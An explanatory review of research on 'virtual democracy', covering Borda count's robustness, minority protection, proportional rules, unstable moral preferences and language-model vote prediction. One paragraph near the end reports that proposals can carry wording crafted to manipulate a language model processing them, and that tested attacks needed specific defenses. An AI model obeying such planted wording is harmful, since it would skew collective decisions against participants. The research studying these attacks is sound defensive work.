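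Even among more democratic rules, stability alone doesn't single out Borda count. Heilman showed that plurality is as stable as Borda count in the limit of many random voters, although it ignores everything below each voter's first choice. To distinguish Borda count, Heilman considered only rules that never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. He conjectured that Borda count is the most stable of these when each voter has little influence and each candidate has an equal chance of winning. In *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026), Heilman proved a result about plurality that implies the conjecture for three candidates when at least 60% of ballots are replaced at random. That is far more noise than any useful prediction model would produce. The conjecture remains largely open for four or more candidates.

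The robustness test doesn't measure whether a rule's ranking on the true votes is acceptable, as the A, B, C profile shows. On a large noisy version of that profile, Borda count and every PMC rule return the same ranking, B, A, C. Borda count passes the test because it would also return this ranking on the true votes, while the PMC rules fail because they would return A, B, C. If the 55% should prevail, both noisy outputs are equally wrong, and better predictions wouldn't fix Borda count's. Someone who thinks B is the better compromise would consider both outputs right and the PMC result improved by the errors. Robustness is therefore a good reason to choose between rules whose rankings on the true votes would be equally acceptable.

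## How was the paper received, and what has later work found?

In August 2019, Adrian Colyer covered the paper on his blog about computer science research and treated it as a plain recommendation, advising anyone combining noisy rankings to "use the Borda count!" He skipped the proofs and reported that no PMC rule is robust to noise, although Theorem 2 shows only that such rules can fail.

Kahng's 2021 thesis combines the theorems and the food-donation study in one chapter. It presents virtual democracy as a way to automate decisions that have "no universally agreed-upon function to optimize". In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) call Borda count "the canonical aggregator of predicted rankings in virtual democracy".

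The later papers discussed here raise problems that the two theorems don't cover, but they don't dispute either theorem. The first problem is what happens to people who are regularly outvoted.

### Are minorities served?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) first raised the worry about a different method in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. In that method, a designer averages people's weights into a single list and uses that list for every decision. They imagined two groups of unequal size, with everyone in a group holding the same weights.

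It helps to picture each list of weights as an arrow. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows that are 90 degrees apart order half of all pairs differently, and two opposite arrows disagree about every pair. The average of the two groups' arrows lies between them, but too close to the majority's. For a minority of 30%, the geometry gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of disputes the minority wins |
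|---|---|
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

So the minority gets less than its share, and the shortfall is worst when the groups disagree most.

Dishonest answers make this worse. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own so that the average equals the weights it wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable pair of strategies.

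They say little about Borda count, except that it doesn't necessarily solve strategic voting. But it can be harsher on a minority than averaging, even when everyone is honest. With only two options it is the same as majority rule, so a united 70% would win every dispute, whatever the angle.

One solution is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge the standard objection that this leaves too much to chance.

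Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, found ways to share decisions among groups of voters without a lottery. Each voter approves some of the options in every round, and a group's past wins count against it in later rounds. In one of these methods, the Method of Equal Shares, every voter starts with the same budget of imaginary money, each decision has a fixed price, and the voters who approve the chosen option split its price. A majority that keeps winning runs out of money, and the minority can then afford some decisions of its own.

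They compared three such rules, which differ in how much the designer must know in advance:

- Proportional Approval Voting gives the strongest guarantees but needs every voter's preferences for every round before it makes the first decision.
- The Method of Equal Shares needs only the total number of rounds.
- Sequential Phragmén needs neither.

A food charity doesn't know what donations will arrive next month, or how many, so Sequential Phragmén would suit it best.

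Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on Moral Machine data. Each person had answered too few questions to be modeled accurately, so they fitted one model to each of 197 countries and treated the countries as voters. They created 100 decisions with 100 options each, chosen to produce a lot of disagreement, and had each country approve its predicted favorite. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from each country.

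The single model made the same choice as a count of approvals in 84% of rounds. Although it was trained on balanced data, it mostly reproduced the most popular view instead of blending the countries' views in proportion. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. The experiment didn't include Borda count, and it took the predicted votes as given, so it can't show how prediction errors affect these rules.

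### The food-donation data again

Baharav and colleagues tested Borda count directly, using learned models from the food-donation study. Each of the 19 voters had a set of weights on the seven features. The researchers gave all voters equal votes, although the study's participants had chosen to give staff more voting power.

Their standard is individual proportionality. A voter with a share α of the votes should agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs of options, averaged over many lists. To score a rule, they divide each voter's agreement by α and take the lowest result, so a score of 1 means even the worst-served voter gets the promised share. With 19 equal voters, α is about 5.3%.

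This standard is easy to meet, since a ranking drawn at random would on average agree with everyone on half of all pairs, for a score of 9.5. A rule that scores 1 may still reverse nearly all of one person's preferences.

They compared five rules: the ordinary average of the weights, the geometric median (a kind of average that outliers affect less), Borda count, and two rules designed for proportionality.

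**The angular mean** also produces one fixed list of weights. It is the arrow with the smallest total squared angle to the voters' arrows, counting each voter by their share. Suppose 70% of voters want exactly the opposite of what the other 30% want. The ordinary average ranks every pair the way the majority does. The angular mean is 54 degrees from the majority and 126 degrees from the minority, so it ranks 70% of pairs the way the majority does and 30% the way the minority does. Baharav and colleagues proved that it always scores at least 1 if the options are spread evenly in all directions.

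In this example, the collective weights can point 54 degrees away from both groups' shared axis only by relying heavily on a feature that neither group cares about. That feature in effect determines who wins each dispute, which could be hard to explain to the people involved.

Lederer introduced **Proportional Sequential Borda** in 2025. It fills the collective ranking from the top: it puts the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's weight according to how much they contributed to that option's score, and repeats the count for the next place. Unlike the angular mean, it can adjust to the options on each list.

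The table gives scores for lists of ten invented recipients. For the middle column, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features that made the voters' views most varied. The last column shows those scores as the share of pairs on which the worst-served voter agreed with the result.

| Rule | All seven features | Two features | Worst-served voter, two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 11 | 1.9 | 10% |
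| Geometric median | 11 | 0.7 | 4% |
| Borda count | 11 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Angular mean | 11 | 2.8 | 15% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 11 | 5.7 | 30% |

On the full data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. The average angle between two participants was 62 degrees, which means that two people typically agreed on about two-thirds of comparisons. Even the worst-served voter agreed with the result on about 58% of them. Minority protection therefore seems to have been a minor issue in the actual food system.

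When voters disagreed more, Borda count did badly for at least one of them, though its score of 1.7 was still above the proportional level. Borda count also sometimes scores higher than the angular mean. On two-feature versions of a kidney-allocation dataset and the Moral Machine data, it scored 11 and 4.5, against 3.3 and 1.9 for the angular mean. Proportional Sequential Borda scored much higher than both, with 76 and 30. These scores can't be compared between datasets because the highest possible score equals the number of voters, which was 404 for the kidney data and 137 for Moral Machine.

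In the hardest test, Baharav and colleagues kept only samples of voters who fell into sharply separated camps. Borda count's score stayed near 1, and often dropped below it, regardless of the number of voters. As the number of voters grew, the scores of the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda rose roughly in proportion, so the worst-served voters kept a fairly steady share of agreement under those rules but a shrinking share under Borda count.

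The study assumes that the learned weights are correct. It shows that a 10-degree error in the final collective weights would reduce any voter's agreement by at most 5.6 percentage points, but this is not a guarantee like Theorem 1, which starts from errors in each person's predicted ranking. A designer who expects deep and lasting divisions has good reason to prefer a proportional rule, but would give up the paper's robustness guarantee.

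### Do people have a stable preference to predict?

All these methods assume that each person has a definite view for the model to learn. Two studies of kidney allocation tested this by asking the same people the same questions more than once.

Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. For controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it.

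In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time. The weights that best explained their choices also shifted between sessions for several participants. Simple models predicted the less stable participants less accurately, and the models' accuracy declined over time.

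This complicates the meaning of β, the share of comparisons that a model predicts correctly. If someone gives their less usual answer one time in ten, a perfect model of their usual view would match only 90% of their answers. Some of what Kahng and colleagues count as the algorithm's error may be the person's inconsistency. In that case, the measured accuracy understates how well the model matches the person's settled view, and the φ calculated from it is too high.

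A real change of mind, by contrast, makes the model out of date, and its errors repeat in every decision until someone retrains it. If an event changes many people's minds at once, their models will all be wrong in the same direction, which violates Theorem 1's assumption that errors are independent. A designer can't distinguish between these cases using accuracy on a single set of test questions. They would have to ask some questions again after a few weeks, and perhaps ask people why their answers changed.

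### Does accuracy on individuals protect the collective result?

Theorem 1 derives a guarantee about the group from accuracy on individual comparisons. In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions for individuals give accurate results for the group in practice, though they used a different kind of vote.

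They studied online consultations in which people submit proposals and mark others' proposals "agree" or "disagree". Nobody can read thousands of proposals, so platforms may use a model to fill in the missing votes. They used 14 datasets, including four new consultations from the French platform Make.org with about 89,500 participants, 1.2 million votes and 22 languages.

The team trained most of the models on 70% of the known votes and tested them on another 15%. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "agree" votes and the share of "disagree" votes that a model predicts correctly. They then checked whether the predictions preserved three features of the group's opinion:

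- the approval rate of each proposal
- approval within groups such as age bands or political camps
- the clusters of people who tend to vote alike

Two models can have the same balanced accuracy but predict different levels of approval. Suppose 80% of people support a proposal. A model that correctly identifies 90% of supporters and 70% of opponents predicts 78% approval, while one that correctly identifies 70% of supporters and 90% of opponents predicts 58%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%.

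In the measured results, too, differences in balanced accuracy across models and datasets explained only 5% of the variation in how well the models preserved approval rates, 14% for voting clusters and 13% for approval within political groups. The most accurate model, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked only fifth on the first two measures and sixth on the third.

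No model did well overall. For each proposal, Lequeu and colleagues calculated a range that should contain the true approval rate 95% of the time. No model's estimates fell inside that range for 95% of proposals on any dataset. Even the best model had an average error of about 22 percentage points for the group whose approval it predicted least accurately on each proposal.

That last figure probably reflects chance as well as bad prediction. It comes from the three datasets with information about participants, and two of these have only about six votes per proposal in total. With so few votes, a group's measured approval can be far from its real approval, and picking the worst group for each proposal exaggerates the effect. The failure on overall approval rates is stronger evidence because it covers all 14 datasets.

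Collecting more votes from each person improved balanced accuracy and reduced the errors within groups, but had little effect on overall approval rates or the voting clusters. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that some of the problem comes from the models themselves rather than a shortage of data.

These consultations don't use rankings or the Borda count, so the results don't contradict Theorem 1. But they do give reason to doubt that a good accuracy score means the collective result can be trusted. That inference works in the theorem because errors are assumed to be independent and to follow a known pattern. With real models, a designer should also compare the predicted result with a real vote on a sample of cases.

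### What changes when language models predict the votes?

The food-donation models used seven numbers about each recipient. A language model can process a proposal written in ordinary words, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports an early test of this idea, first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024.

The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed 267 volunteers pairs of policies from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The volunteers made about 33 choices each, for a total of 8,719 choices among 67 policies. The researchers trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education, location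 and political leaning.

The language models predicted 69% to 77% of choices correctly. The learned models in the food study averaged 83%, but they used each person's own earlier answers, which the language models did not have. The language models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons than a simpler method that assumes everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their side, so their predictions reflected more than party loyalty.

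The six models also made errors that Theorem 1 doesn't allow for. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. The less predictable groups would therefore lose influence, as the food charity's volunteers could. Some predictions also depended on which policy came first in the question, and in some cases a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

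The collective results were better than one might expect from these figures. The researchers scored each policy by the share of its comparisons that it won, a method they call "Borda inspired". They then measured how closely the scores from a small sample matched those from all 267 people, using R², which is 100% for a perfect straight-line match. A random 5% of participants, about 13 people, gave an R² of about 30%. Adding predicted choices for roughly 50 more people raised it to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 points. Predictions that also used a person's own earlier choices, as virtual democracy does, helped more.

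This fits the idea behind the Borda result, that many individual errors cancel out in an average score. But R² measures the overall match, and it could be high even if two policies near the top had changed places. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is weak evidence of what current models could do.

Language models also bring a new risk, because someone who writes a proposal can include wording meant to manipulate the model that processes it. Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on models that draft consensus statements and found that they need specific defenses. A linear model whose only input is the distance to a food pantry doesn't have this risk, because it takes no text.

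Procaccia, who co-wrote the 2019 ICML paper, has since worked on guarantees for this kind of system. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) cites the 2019 paper as part of a wider effort to use AI to scale up democratic processes. Its system produces a short set of statements representing a population's range of opinion. GPT-4o writes candidate statements and predicts how each person would rate them, based on what that person has written.

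With perfect predictions, the method guarantees fair representation to every sufficiently large group that shares a view. The guarantee weakens gradually as predictions get less accurate, so a group may have to be somewhat larger, or more dissatisfied with the statement assigned to it, to be protected.

Theorem 1's guarantee allows any single prediction to be badly wrong, as long as such errors are rare and independent. The newer guarantee covers the shared errors that Theorem 1 excludes, even if every prediction is wrong in the same direction, but only if none is wrong by more than a fixed amount. A single larger error by GPT-4o would violate that assumption.
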